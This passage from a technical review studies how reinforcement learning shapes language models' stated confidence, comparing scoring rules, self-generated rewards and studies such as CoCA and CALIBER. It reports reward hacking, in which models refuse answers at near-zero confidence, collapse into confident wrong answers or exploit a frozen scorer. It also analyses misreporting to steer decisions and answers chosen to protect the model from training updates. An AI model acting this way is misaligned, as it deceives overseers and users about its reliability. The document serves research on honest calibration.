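| Code | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 77.5% | 77.4% |
| Factual | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 29.0% | 29.2% |

Separate rewards gave clearly better confidence reports on code, where the joint version's confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The joint version had a lower average ECE on maths, but that average gives equal weight to four tests of very different sizes. The joint version's advantage came from two competitions with 30 problems each. On MATH-500, which has 500 problems, ECE was 0.06 with separate rewards and 0.12 with the joint version.

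The joint version's maths accuracy was 2.9 points higher than that of the version with separate rewards, but 2.5 of those points come from one competition, where the joint version solved four problems and the other solved one. A difference of three problems is too small to show that the joint version learned to write confidence numbers that help it solve problems.

The ablation doesn't isolate credit for influence, because joint rewards also make it harder to learn from the confidence reward. Whether an answer is right varies a lot between attempts for reasons unrelated to the stated number, and in the joint version this variation affects the updates to the confidence tokens. That could produce uninformative reports even if f is flat. Both versions used the group target, so comparing them can't show how much that target helps. To isolate credit for influence, a developer would need to measure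 the slope of f with forced numbers, then check whether joint rewards shift reports in the direction expected from that slope.

### When confidence is the only reward

In another run, Li and colleagues trained a model for accuracy, then trained it further on the confidence reward alone. The confidence reward rose while the responses became much shorter. When asked for the value of x that makes two vectors parallel, the model stated a confidence of 0.003 and replied that it needed more context, although the question contained all the necessary information.

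This is another form of the deliberate wrong answer that scores well when the model gives it zero confidence. The group target weakens the incentive to fail on any single attempt, but it doesn't penalize failure. Once most attempts at a question are refusals, the target is close to zero, and reporting confidence near zero earns an almost perfect reward. CoCA avoids this by continuing to reward right answers.

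### Separate reports before and after reasoning

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to state its confidence twice, once before reasoning and once after answering. The target for the first number is the group's success rate, as in CoCA, while the target for the second is whether that particular answer is right, because by then the model can take its own reasoning into account.

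Unlike CoCA, CALIBER adds up all the rewards and applies the total to the whole response. The total therefore gives the early report full credit for any effect it has on the answer and for making the late report easier to get right. With f(q) = 0.6 + 0.2q, the best-scoring early report would be about 10 percentage points too high if the late report always distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and about 16 points too high if the late report added no information. These figures are inferred from the reward formula, and they would be much smaller if the slope of f were close to zero.

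Finlay and colleagues tested CALIBER on models with 7 and 30 billion parameters. On maths problems, the smaller model's ECE with CALIBER was 0.028, compared with 0.059 for the best method with a single report. The larger model's was 0.022, close to the 0.023 of a simplified version of CoCA without separate token rewards. But that version's reports barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.508 compared with CALIBER's 0.797.

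These figures measure only CALIBER's late report, so they can't show whether the early one was honest. The same is true of an experiment in which Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets. On maths, the swap slightly improved the smaller model's ECE, from 0.028 to 0.024, but worsened the larger model's, from 0.022 to 0.087. On three other sets of questions, the original targets gave a lower ECE for both models. These results are good evidence that the late report should have its own answer as its target, but only indirect evidence about the early report.

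The early report was also harder to train. When Finlay and colleagues used all the rewards from the start, the early reports collapsed to a handful of values because the other rewards varied much more between attempts. This supports the explanation that combining rewards drowns out the confidence signal. They solved the problem by leaving out the reward for right answers while training the early report for the first 400 of the smaller model's 500 steps.

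This stage resembles the one that made CoCA's model refuse to answer, yet CALIBER's smaller model finished with 78.0% accuracy, versus 78.9% after training for accuracy alone. One likely reason is that CALIBER gave no confidence reward unless a program could extract an answer from the response. The final 100 steps also rewarded right answers, which could have restored some lost accuracy.

The late report isn't independent of the early one, because the model can see its first number when it writes the second. On questions unlike those in training, the smaller model raised its confidence by an average of 5.0 points when its answer was right and lowered it by 3.6 points when it was wrong. These changes are in the right direction, but they may be small partly because the model tends to stay close to its first number. Forcing the model to state a particular early number would also test this.

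Asking the model for a second rating can also make the reward improper. In *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026), the model rates both its reasoning and its answer. The reward combines the Brier score with a correctness bonus, then subtracts a penalty based on the squared gap between the two ratings if the answer is right, or on the squared reasoning rating if it is wrong. Suppose both penalties have a weight of 1 and the answer has a 70% chance of being right, whatever the model reports. The expected reward is then highest when the model rates its answer at 58% and its reasoning at 40%.

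Despite this, Lee and Lee report that their method gives better calibration than Damani and colleagues' method. For a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the average ECE was 0.18 instead of 0.22 on maths and 0.16 instead of 0.20 on other questions. The models were overconfident to begin with, so a reward that favours reports below the true probability may have corrected this. A low ECE after training therefore doesn't show that the reward makes honesty the best strategy.

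### Small models and hidden reasoning

The models in these training studies have 1.5 to 30 billion parameters, and most write out their reasoning. Frontier models may behave differently, especially if they can solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning.

A model that can do much of the work before writing anything may already have an answer when it states its confidence. The number would then influence less of the work, and f would be flatter than for a small model that works everything out in text. The number could still affect the hidden computation that follows, and developers couldn't detect this by reading the reasoning. They could instead make the model state different numbers and compare its accuracy, because that experiment needs only the number and the graded answer.

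## Training that changes the beliefs being reported

Forcing a model to state different confidence numbers shows how the stated number affects a single answer. Training changes the model itself, so its confidence score may improve because it reports its belief more accurately, because the belief has changed, or because the behaviour the belief is about has changed.

### Three ways a confidence score can rise

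Suppose half of a model's questions are familiar and half are unfamiliar. It answers a familiar question correctly on 80% of attempts. It answers an unfamiliar one correctly on 40% of attempts and gives the same wrong answer on the other 60%. At first it states 90% confidence in every answer. The table uses invented numbers to show three changes that would raise its score.

| Change | Stated confidence (familiar, unfamiliar) | Success rate (familiar, unfamiliar) | Overall accuracy | Brier score | Brier score plus bonus |
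|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 90%, 90% | 80%, 40% | 60% | −0.33 | 0.27 |
| The report moves to the belief | 80%, 40% | 80%, 40% | 60% | −0.20 | 0.40 |
| The model learns more | 90%, 90% | 90%, 90% | 90% | −0.09 | **0.81** |
| The model always gives its most common answer | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 50% | **0** | 0.50 |

In the last row, the model has learned nothing new about its subject and can still distinguish only familiar questions from unfamiliar ones. But because it has stopped varying its answers, it can predict perfectly which ones will be right. It has the best Brier score in the table despite having the worst accuracy. With the correctness bonus, learning scores highest, but the predictable model still scores higher than the one that reports honestly and is right more often. This is because an honest report with the bonus has an expected score equal to the square of the success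 rate, and the average square rises when the rates move apart.

A developer could tell these changes apart by measuring accuracy and how much the model's answers vary, before and after training. If accuracy on new questions rises, the model has learned something. If its answers to the same question agree more often but accuracy doesn't rise, its behaviour has only become more predictable.

A measurement taken from the model's activations would help show whether the belief changed. Researchers often use a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on activations to predict something, such as whether the model's answer will be right. If training improved only the reports, a probe should predict correctness about as well as before, and the stated numbers should move closer to the probe's estimates. The developer would need to train a new probe for each version of the model, because an update can change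 where the activations carry this information.

Probes can mislead, though. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, trained probes on five small Qwen2.5 models to predict whether repeated answers to a question would agree. On factual questions, the probes usually worked from the earliest layers. But in 9 of 11 cases, the probe at that depth did no better than a classifier given only the question's words. A probe may therefore detect the kind of question rather than the model's knowledge of it.

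*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) used answer probabilities to measure Qwen3-8B's calibration before and after training. The training rewarded the model for agreeing with planted wrong answers, with an extra reward for confident wording. Despite the title, calibration barely changed. Expected calibration error on 1,000 multiple-choice questions went from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.38). The model had resisted the planted answers before training, so 750 updates may have been too few to change it much. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports a clearer effect. Reinforcement learning made Qwen3-4B overconfident, and further supervised training restored its calibration.

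### Labels from an earlier model

A developer can create confidence labels by running a model many times on each question and recording how often it succeeds. These labels become outdated as the model improves.

We can describe this with a response function that changes between updates. Let f_t(q) = a_t + 0.2q be the chance of success after a report of q at update t, and suppose a_t rises from 0.4 to 0.6 as the model learns. The accurate report then rises from 50% to 75%. If the developer continues to use the original labels, the model keeps reporting 50% when it is right 70% of the time.

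Fresh labels reduce this error, but the report still lags while the model is improving. If the success rate rises by v per update, each update closes a share η of the gap between the report and its label, and the labels are k updates old, the report settles below the current success rate by

lag = v/η + kv

Suppose a_t rises by 0.2 percentage points per update, and the success rate rises by 0.25 points because the rising report also helps the model succeed. If each update closes a tenth of the gap between the report and its label, the report trails the success rate by 2.5 points with fresh labels and by 12.5 points with labels that are 40 updates old. CoCA keeps the label age, k, close to zero by taking its targets from the current model's attempts.

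How quickly a correction becomes inaccurate depends on the training. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) tests this with a calibration temperature, a single number that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. The paper fits the temperature before training and applies it again after five rounds. When an eight-billion-parameter model trained on its own outputs, the old temperature gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.086, and refitting it gave 0.084. When the model trained on reference data instead, the old temperature gave 0.247 and refitting gave 0.059. A developer therefore can't assume that a correction will last, but may not need to replace it after every round.

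Outdated confidence labels can still be a useful starting point for training. According to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models often begin reinforcement learning with their stated confidence bunched in a narrow range, so training has few different reports to compare. The paper's method, CalibSFT, first trains the model on confidence targets taken from its own sampled answers. This spreads out the reports, and later reinforcement learning can correct the targets that have become outdated. CalibSFT improved calibration across 16 benchmarks.

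### Estimating a moving target

When a model's reports affect the data for its next update, an error in one round carries over into the next. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, calculate how much uncertainty this adds. For a single report, their result simplifies to

Vₜ₊₁ = g²Vₜ + s²

Here Vₜ is the variance of the report at round t, s² is the variance due to the current round's limited sample, and g is how much a small change in the current report changes the next one. When a developer repeatedly refits a report to the observed success rate, g is the slope of f.

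g is −0.4 for the model that checks its work when its confidence is low. With 400 answers per round, the current sample alone gives a standard error of about 2.4 points near the fixed point, and errors inherited from earlier rounds raise it to 2.6. If g were 0.9, inherited errors would more than double the standard error.

Gao and colleagues show how to estimate g by deploying slightly altered versions of a model and comparing the data they produce. They also construct confidence intervals for the stable point and widen them to allow for the distance training still has to cover. In a simulated lending market with strong feedback, their 95% intervals contained the stable point in 96.6% of runs. Ignoring inherited errors lowered this to 92.1%. An interval based on a single round of fitting contained the stable point in only 4.4% of runs, because one round left the model too far from it.

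They also tested a small program that sends each question to a fast or a slow mode of a language model. The program picks a mode for each of five attempts, and the mode that produced the best attempt becomes a label for its next update. The interval contained the stable point 84.9% of the time after one round and 98.6% of the time after 55 rounds. Inherited errors made almost no difference because the feedback was weak, with g about 0.07.

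The language model didn't change in this test. The theory requires the data to depend on the current settings in the same way every round, and a drifting response function breaks that condition if the developer tracks only the report. Treating all the model's weights as settings would restore the condition, but the theory also requires the loss to curve upwards in every setting, and it would no longer do so. These methods would therefore suit a small confidence module on top of a frozen model better than a model that is still learning.

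Training questions can also make a report look more accurate than it is. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, study predictions that change the sample used for training. In the worst case, the predictions make themselves true in the sample but false in the wider population. Similarly, a language model might memorise its training questions, so that its high confidence is accurate on them, but still be overconfident on new ones. A developer should therefore measure both accuracy and calibration on questions kept out of training.

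### When the model supplies its own target

If the labels come from outside the model, a fixed point is informative, because answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Some developers lack such labels and use the model's own outputs instead. They might reward the model for giving the answer that most of its attempts agree on, for being certain about the words it writes, or for producing work that it grades highly itself.

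Suppose a developer scores stated confidence by whether an attempt matches the model's most common answer. If 70% of attempts match, the accurate report is 70%, whether that answer is right or wrong, and the same holds for any other level of agreement. A model that always gives the same wrong answer with 100% confidence therefore gets the same perfect score as a model that is always right with 100% confidence. Self-grading has the same weakness, since a model can approve all its answers and correctly predict that it will.

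Training on votes also pushes the model towards complete agreement. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analyse a reward of 1 for matching the majority answer and 0 otherwise, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the current model. If p is the majority answer's share of attempts, the best new share is

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

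This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). Suppose that factor is 2 and the model gives a wrong answer on 40% of attempts and the right one on 30%. If every round reached the optimum, the wrong answer's share would rise to 57%, 73% and then 84%, while the right answer's share would fall to 8%. In practice, each update moves only part of the way toward the optimum. He et al. prove that the majority answer's share still converges to 100% if the same answer remains the majority answer and its share keeps rising. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) has a similar result.

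### Experiments with self-generated rewards

Early experiments gave encouraging results. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) rewarded models for *self-certainty*, the average distance over a response between the model's next-token probabilities and a uniform distribution. They trained on 7,500 maths problems, with seven attempts at each, and compared this reward with two others. The table gives the accuracy of their three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

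| Reward | MATH500 (maths) | GSM8K (maths) | LiveCodeBench (code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.4% | 67.3% | 9.3% |
| Correct answers | 63.6% | 82.6% | 8.5% |
| Most common answer | 63.6% | 82.0% | 8.6% |
| Self-certainty | 61.2% | 79.2% | 15.3% |

Training on self-certainty, without any correct answers, produced most of the improvement in maths that training on correct answers did, and a larger improvement in code. Self-certainty also separated right answers from wrong ones better after this training than after training on correct answers, although the model had become more certain overall.

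Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a seven-billion-parameter maths model using majority votes over its 32 attempts at each problem. On two sets of problems, its peak accuracy roughly matched that of training on correct answers. On the harder DAPO set, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed, even as the model's attempts agreed more. By the end, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This is an extreme form of the confidently wrong fixed point, because an answer repeated in every attempt always wins the vote.

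Later work suggests that such collapses are common. In a study by He and colleagues, training a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters on each of five self-generated rewards raised accuracy at first and then lowered it. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, while rewarding low entropy led to repetition. Accuracy declined more slowly when the reward was based on majority votes or self-certainty, but even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 updates. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also found that these two rewards failed in long training runs, except when majority votes were used with one model specialised in maths.

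A developer who reads only a model's reasoning might miss the symptoms of collapse. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that a model trained on votes can keep writing well-structured reasoning while giving a consistent wrong final answer. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) tries to prevent collapse by rewarding a response only when several comparisons of its certainty support it. Its method improves on earlier ones, but all of the rewards still come from the model's own probabilities.

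Freezing the source of the reward can stabilize training or make the reward easier to exploit. Shafayat and colleagues kept training stable by using the original model's stored majority answers as fixed labels. But when Zhao and colleagues used a frozen copy of the original model to score self-certainty, the trained model learned to exploit it after about 100 updates. It added an already solved problem to its response, which raised its score while accuracy collapsed. Updating the scorer along with the model prevented this in their experiment. A likely explanation is that only one answer can match a stored label, whereas a frozen scorer rates any text the model writes, so the model can search for text that scores well. Fixed labels may therefore be safer than updated ones if updating lets the model influence its own target.

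### Why wrong votes can still teach something

The convergence proof covers one question at a time, but a language model uses the same weights for all of them. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found that in large batches a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's response to it. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions. The combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them, because the contributions from other questions moved the model toward correct answers.

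The effect of labeling errors depends on whether they have something in common. When Wilson and colleagues flipped up to 30% of the correct labels at random, the errors cancelled out and the average direction of the update didn't change. Flipping the same share by a rule, which targeted the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones, did change the direction. A widespread misconception would be more like the rule-based errors.

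This helps explain a surprising result from He and colleagues. They trained a model on 32 problems where almost every majority answer was wrong, and it still improved on other maths tests. It also became more certain of its wrong answers to the training problems. Training on correct labels still worked better, so Wilson and colleagues don't claim that votes can fully replace them.

These experiments rewarded agreement or certainty, not a stated probability. We can infer that a model trained to match its confidence to its votes would become more confident as its answers became more uniform. Early in training, the added confidence might be justified, because accuracy would also be rising. After a collapse, the model would claim near certainty and almost always be wrong, with no sign of the problem in its score.

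### How a model computes its stated confidence

Knowing where a model's stated confidence comes from helps us tell whether training has changed a belief. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) examines this mainly in Gemma 3 27B, which answered short factual questions and rated its confidence without writing out any reasoning. The study compares two explanations. The model might work out its confidence only when it has to write the rating, or it might do so while finishing the answer and retrieve the result later.

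The evidence favours retrieval. Changing the activations at the line break just after the answer raised or lowered the rating, with the largest effect in layers 21 to 25. Changing them at the colon just before the rating had the largest effect in layers 30 to 35. The researchers then copied activations at the line break from a question with a low rating to one with a high rating. The high rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Copying between two questions with high ratings had much less effect.

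The activations at the line break also explained much of the variation in ratings that the answer's token probabilities didn't, so the rating reflects more than how readily the model produced the words. But when the researchers disrupted the answer and then restored these activations, only part of the original confidence returned, which suggests that the model uses other routes too.

A developer can therefore examine the activations that follow the answer, both before and after training. If they predict correctness equally well at both points but the stated confidence has become more accurate, training has probably improved the reporting. If they predict correctness better after training, it has probably improved the model's evaluation of its answers. This test is inferred from the experiments, and it may not work as well for long reasoning, where a model can revise its confidence many times.

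The number also depends heavily on how the developer asks for it. Ghosh and colleagues asked five models for their confidence in three formats across six sets of questions. In one format, the models gave a number from 0 to 100. In another, they chose one of five verbal labels. In the third, they could answer or pass, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for passing. The correlation was 0.13 between numbers and labels, 0.25 between labels and the decision to answer, and −0.07 between numbers and that decision.

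The stated confidence levels were nearly useless because 87% of them were 90% or higher. Under the scoring for the last format, a model should answer whenever its chance of being right exceeds two thirds. Yet the models declined to answer 27% of the questions where they had stated at least 90% confidence. The largest model tested had only seven billion parameters, and newer models may be more consistent. Still, a low calibration error in one format is weak evidence that training changed a belief the model uses elsewhere. A developer could train confidence in one format and test the others. If the others improve too, the training probably changed something the formats share.

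### Answers chosen for their effect on training

The training effects described so far occur whether or not the model takes them into account. A model that knows it is in training could also choose an answer because of how the resulting update would change it. Suppose it believes one answer is right but expects the grader to reward another. Its honest answer would earn a low reward, and the update would make honest answers less likely. The model might therefore give the answer it expects to be rewarded, hoping to protect its honesty. This would probably fail, because rewarding that answer makes both the answer and the reasoning that led to it more likely in future.

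The same conflict could arise with stated confidence if a grader rewards numbers that don't match the model's beliefs. Under a strictly proper rule with accurate labels and a flat response function, honest reports earn the most on average, so an honest model would have no reason to misreport. With stale labels or self-generated targets, however, an honest report can score worse than a false one.

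## Scoring methods that restore honest reports

Stop-gradient training removes the reward for changing the outcome from a model's updates, but selection can reintroduce it, for example when the developer keeps the best-scoring of several runs. Another approach is to change the scoring rule so that a model fully rewarded for its influence still scores best by reporting a fixed point, or something close to one.

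### Scoring rules with a guaranteed maximum error

For a yes-or-no outcome, the best-scoring report q differs from the true success rate by g(q)f′(q)/g′(q). If the slope of f always lies between −L and L, the error is at most L × |g(q)|/g′(q). Oesterheld and colleagues prove a version of this bound for any number of outcomes. Their version also covers best-scoring reports of 0% and 100%, where the exact formula fails.

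Under the Brier score, a report can be wrong by at most L times its distance from 50%. If L is 0.2, a report of 60% can be wrong by at most 2 points and a report of 95% by at most 9. With the correctness bonus, the limit becomes L times the report itself, which is 12 and 19 points for the same two reports. When L is below 1, dividing any of these limits by 1 − L gives the greatest possible distance between the report and the fixed point.

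With n possible outcomes, the quadratic rule's error is at most L times the distance between the report and an even split. That distance is at most √((n − 1)/n), so the error never exceeds L√((n − 1)/n). In Oesterheld and colleagues' two-outcome simulations, the worst errors reached the bound for slopes up to 0.5. With five outcomes, the bound based on L alone exceeded the actual error by 0.40 on average. Including the report's distance from an even split reduced this excess to 0.06, but a user can calculate that tighter bound only after seeing the report.

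To make the error small everywhere, a developer needs a rule for which g(q)/g′(q) is small at every report. An exponential does this. If g(q) = e^(Kq), the ratio is always 1/K, so the error is at most L/K. The scores are then

right answer: e^(Kq)(1/K + 1 − q)

wrong answer: e^(Kq)(1/K − q)

With K = 20 and f(q) = 0.6 + 0.2q, the highest-scoring report is 76.25%, which is 1 point above the model's actual accuracy of 75.25%. Under the Brier score, the same model's highest-scoring report was 6.7 points too high. This rule also makes a correctness bonus unnecessary, because an honest report scores e^(Kp)/K on average, which rises with p, the chance of being right. A worthless answer rated at zero would get the minimum score.

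The drawback is that the penalty for a given misreport varies enormously with the probability. With K = 20, it grows about sevenfold for every 10 points of probability, so overstating a true probability of 75% by five points is penalized about 22,000 times as heavily as overstating 25% by five points. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule that guarantees a small error has this problem, even for probabilities between 25% and 75%. The ratio between the largest and smallest penalties grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. They warn that a model trained this way may predict much less accurately where the penalties are small.

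A developer could partly even out the stakes by dividing all the rewards for a question by a constant chosen in advance, with a larger constant for easier questions. This wouldn't change which report is best for that question. But the developer would need a rough idea of how likely the answer is to be right, which is what the model is supposed to supply.

If there are several fixed points, the exponential rule favours a report near the highest one. In the bank-run example, a forecaster scored this way would announce a risk of about 90%. A reversed rule, with stakes that rise towards 0%, would favour about 10%. The developer can therefore choose between the highest and lowest fixed points, but has to know which is better for the bank.

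None of this works for forecasts over three outcomes, where Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper scoring rule can make the guaranteed error arbitrarily small. When the forecaster has little influence, the smallest error that any rule can guarantee is at least proportional to L. A language model's confidence in one answer has only two outcomes, so the exponential rule could apply, but it does not cover a model that divides its probability among three candidate answers. The developer also needs an upper limit on the slope of f, and no such limit exists if f jumps.

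### Why ordinary scores cannot always work

Shaping the scoring rule reduces the reward for predictable outcomes relative to the penalty for misreporting, but doesn't remove that reward. Boeken and colleagues' impossibility theorem shows how badly it can distort a forecast.

Suppose a forecaster rates two options. The first succeeds 50% of the time and the second 90%, whatever the forecaster says. The decision-maker takes the second option only if the forecaster gives it a chance of exactly 80%. An honest forecaster says 90%, so the decision-maker takes the first option and the expected Brier score is −0.25. If the forecaster says 80% instead, the decision-maker takes the second option and the expected score is −0.09 − 0.01 = −0.10, which is better even though the forecaster misreported the option taken.

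No real decision-maker would behave like this, but the theorem is about rules that must reward honesty however people respond. The construction is a counterexample to any rule that scores a slightly wrong forecast of an easy event above an honest forecast of a hard one, as nearly every useful scoring rule does. Boeken and colleagues extend the proof to cases where every option has some chance of being chosen.

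### Scoring only the gap

The expected Brier score is −f(q)(1 − f(q)) − (q − f(q))². The first term is minus the variance of the outcome, so it can reward an inaccurate report that makes the outcome more predictable. Boeken and colleagues propose scoring only the second term, which is minus the squared gap between the report q and the probability f(q) it produces. This term is zero for an accurate report and negative for any other, so if an accurate report exists, only accurate reports get the best score. This holds for any response function f.

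It doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because nobody can calculate such a score from a single outcome. One right answer doesn't reveal whether the chance was 60% or 90%. With at least two outcomes that follow the same report, however, the gap can be estimated. If n attempts follow a report of q and a share p̂ of them are right, the estimate is

(p̂ − q)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1)

The first part is too large on average, because p̂ varies by chance even when the report is accurate. The second part estimates how much of the squared gap is due to that variation.

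Suppose a language model writes that it is 80% confident, and the developer then samples ten continuations from that point. Seven reach the right answer. The observed squared gap is (0.7 − 0.8)² = 0.01. Subtracting the correction, 0.7 × 0.3/9 = 0.0233, gives an estimate of −0.0133. The true squared gap can't be negative, but an estimate that is right on average must sometimes be.

| Right answers out of 10, after a report of 80% | Squared gap | Correction | Estimate |
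|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0900 | 0.0278 | 0.0622 |
| 7 | 0.0100 | 0.0233 | −0.0133 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.0178 | −0.0178 |
| 10 | 0.0400 | 0 | 0.0400 |

Over many groups of ten, these estimates average zero if the true success rate after the report is 80%, and 0.01 if it is 70%. The model's reward is the negative of the estimate.

Two attempts are enough for the estimate to be right on average. With two, it simplifies to (y₁ − q)(y₂ − q), where y₁ and y₂ are the outcomes. More attempts make it less noisy. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time whatever confidence it states, and the developer wants the average scores for reports of 80% and 90% to differ by two standard errors. The Brier score needs about 6,400 attempts with each report. The gap estimate needs about 710, in 71 groups of ten, because it cancels much of the random variation in whether answers are right.

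Applying this method to language models is an inference, but they suit it unusually well. A developer can return to the moment just after the model wrote "80%" and run the rest of the work again, whereas nobody can rerun an election after the same published forecast. The method may also need little extra computation, since reinforcement learning often samples many attempts at each question already. Sixteen attempts could be divided into four different confidence reports with four continuations each. CoCA's group target, by contrast, pools attempts that followed different stated confidences.

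The gap score needs a separate reward for right answers, because a worthless answer given 0% confidence has no gap. Adding the two rewards would bring back the incentive to misreport. With f(q) = 0.6 + 0.2q and a bonus of 1 for a right answer, the highest-scoring report would be 90.6%, although the model would be right only 78.1% of the time. The developer would therefore have to apply the gap score to the confidence tokens and the correctness reward to the answer tokens, as CoCA does with its own rewards. If the gap score also applied to the answer tokens, a model that had written "60%" could improve its score by deliberately getting some answers wrong.

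Gap scoring gives every fixed point the same score. In the bank-run example, the forecaster would have no reason to prefer either 90% or 10%, even though one of those announcements would save the bank.

### Audits

Chan reaches a similar solution through audits that penalise misreporting. Suppose the expected penalty is k/2 times the squared distance between the report and the accurate one, p, and the true probability moves a fraction α of the way from p towards the report. When the audit is strong enough to leave a single best report between 0 and 1, that report under the Brier score overstates p by

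α(2p − 1)/(2 − 4α + k)

When α = 0.2 and p = 75%, as in the example where confidence helps, the overstatement is 8.3 points without audits. Reducing it to 1 point takes k = 8.8, or a penalty of 4.4 times the squared distance, and no finite penalty reduces it to zero.

Chan proposes replacing the proper scoring rule with a constant reward, minus the audit penalty. The forecaster then gains nothing from a more predictable outcome and does best by reporting p exactly. For a human expert, this resembles a salary with a penalty for misreporting. Chan doubts that it carries over to algorithms, because it is unclear how to impose the penalty and an auditor needs some knowledge of the true probability to detect a false report. Resampling could meet both objections when a language model reports confidence in its own answers. The auditor can estimate the success rate from the sampled continuations,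 and the gap score applies the penalty by subtracting the estimated gap from a constant reward.

### Conditional reports

A developer can also ask for conditional reports, like the separate Covid-19 forecasts with and without distancing. For example, before a model chooses whether to answer immediately or check its work first, it could state its chance of being right under each option.

Boeken and colleagues prove that if we know only which things can affect which, we can be sure an accurate conditional forecast exists only when its conditions account for every route from the forecast to the outcome. The numbers a language model writes could still affect how carefully it checks, so the developer would need to remove them from the text before the model continues.

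Conditional reports make accurate forecasts possible again, but they don't ensure that honest reports score best. The earlier example from Othman and Sandholm applies here if checking first succeeds 50% of the time, answering now succeeds 25% of the time, and software picks whichever option the model rates higher. If the model reports a 20% chance for checking and the true 25% for answering now, the software picks answering now. The model's expected Brier score then rises from −0.25 to about −0.19, even though it skips the check and is right half as often.

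Othman and Sandholm studied a single forecaster advising a decision-maker who always takes the option with the best forecast. They proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that this option is really the best.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows that markets have the same weakness. In its example, a company will invest in solar or wind power, and a market pays each expert for improving on the previous forecast. Before the last expert reports, the forecast gives solar a 67% chance of profit and wind 40%. The last expert agrees about wind but believes that solar has only a 33% chance. If the expert reports this honestly, the company will choose wind, and the expert will earn nothing because the wind forecast hasn't changed. If the expert also claims that wind has no chance, the company will choose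 solar, and the expert expects to earn 0.22 for correcting the solar forecast.

### Testing the options at random

To restore honest reports, Chen and colleagues give every option some chance of being taken and divide the score by that chance. Suppose the software takes the higher-rated option 90% of the time and the lower-rated one 10%. A score for the lower-rated option is then multiplied by ten, which exactly compensates for how rarely the software tests it.

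In the example with checking, honest reports now have an expected total score of −0.44, made up of −0.25 for checking and −0.19 for the other option. If the model instead gives checking a 20% chance, its expected score for checking falls to −0.34 and the total to −0.53. The total doesn't depend on which option the software favours, so the model can't gain by steering the software.

They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will neglect any question they know the assistant won't grade. But if the assistant might pick any question and gives more weight to those less likely to be picked, students have reason to work on all of them.

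Chen and colleagues prove that their approach requires the decision-maker to take the worse option occasionally, because a forecast about an option with no chance of being taken is never tested. A doctor couldn't accept even a small chance of giving a harmful treatment. Making the chance very small also makes the scores noisy. An option taken 1% of the time has its score multiplied by 100, so the developer needs far more data to average out the noise.

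This drawback largely disappears while a language model is in training. Answering an exam question without checking harms nobody, and the developer can run both options from the same point and score both forecasts, so neither random choice nor reweighting is needed. This is again an inference from developers' ability to rerun a model's work, and it applies only to training. A model that has learned to plan for its score might still misreport after deployment if it expects to be scored on only one option.

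### Paying for the result

If the decision-maker can say how good each result is, the forecaster can be rewarded for good results too. Boeken and colleagues combine a reward equal to the decision-maker's benefit with a small proper score for the forecast of the chosen option. The benefit and the score each run from 0 to 1, and the weight on the score must be no larger than the smallest difference in expected benefit between any two options. This limit ensures that the forecaster can't gain enough from an easier forecast to make up for steering the decision-maker to a worse option. For example, if the options' success rates always differ by more than 10 percentage points, a weight of 0.1 is safe.

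The Brier score with a correctness bonus of 1 already rewards an honest forecast more when the option is more likely to succeed, so it doesn't need such a small weight. The model therefore does best by steering the software towards the option most likely to succeed and rating that option honestly. This assumes that the ratings don't affect the work and that being right is all that matters. If checking takes a lot of computing time, the reward has to account for that.

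Even then, the forecasts for the other options needn't be accurate. In the example above, the model could report any chance below 50% for answering now without changing its reward. A user comparing the two forecasts would therefore learn little about how much checking helps.

### Competition between forecasters

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) uses a second forecaster to remove the incentive to steer. Each forecaster rates every option, and the decision-maker chooses one. Each forecaster's final score is its own proper score minus the other's, or minus the average of the others' if there are more than two. If a forecaster steers the decision-maker to a more predictable option, both proper scores rise together, so the difference between them stays the same.

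Hudson's example of the problem is an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. A forecaster who gives a single number and wants the best Brier score should say 70%. The patient then gets no extra care, so the risk is 90% and the expected score is −0.13. Any higher forecast would trigger the care, which would lower the risk to 20% and make the forecast badly wrong.

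Asking for conditional forecasts doesn't help if there is only one forecaster. If the forecaster reports honestly, the unit gives extra care and the expected score is −0.16. If the forecaster falsely claims that the risk with extra care is 95%, the unit withholds that care and the expected score rises to −0.09.

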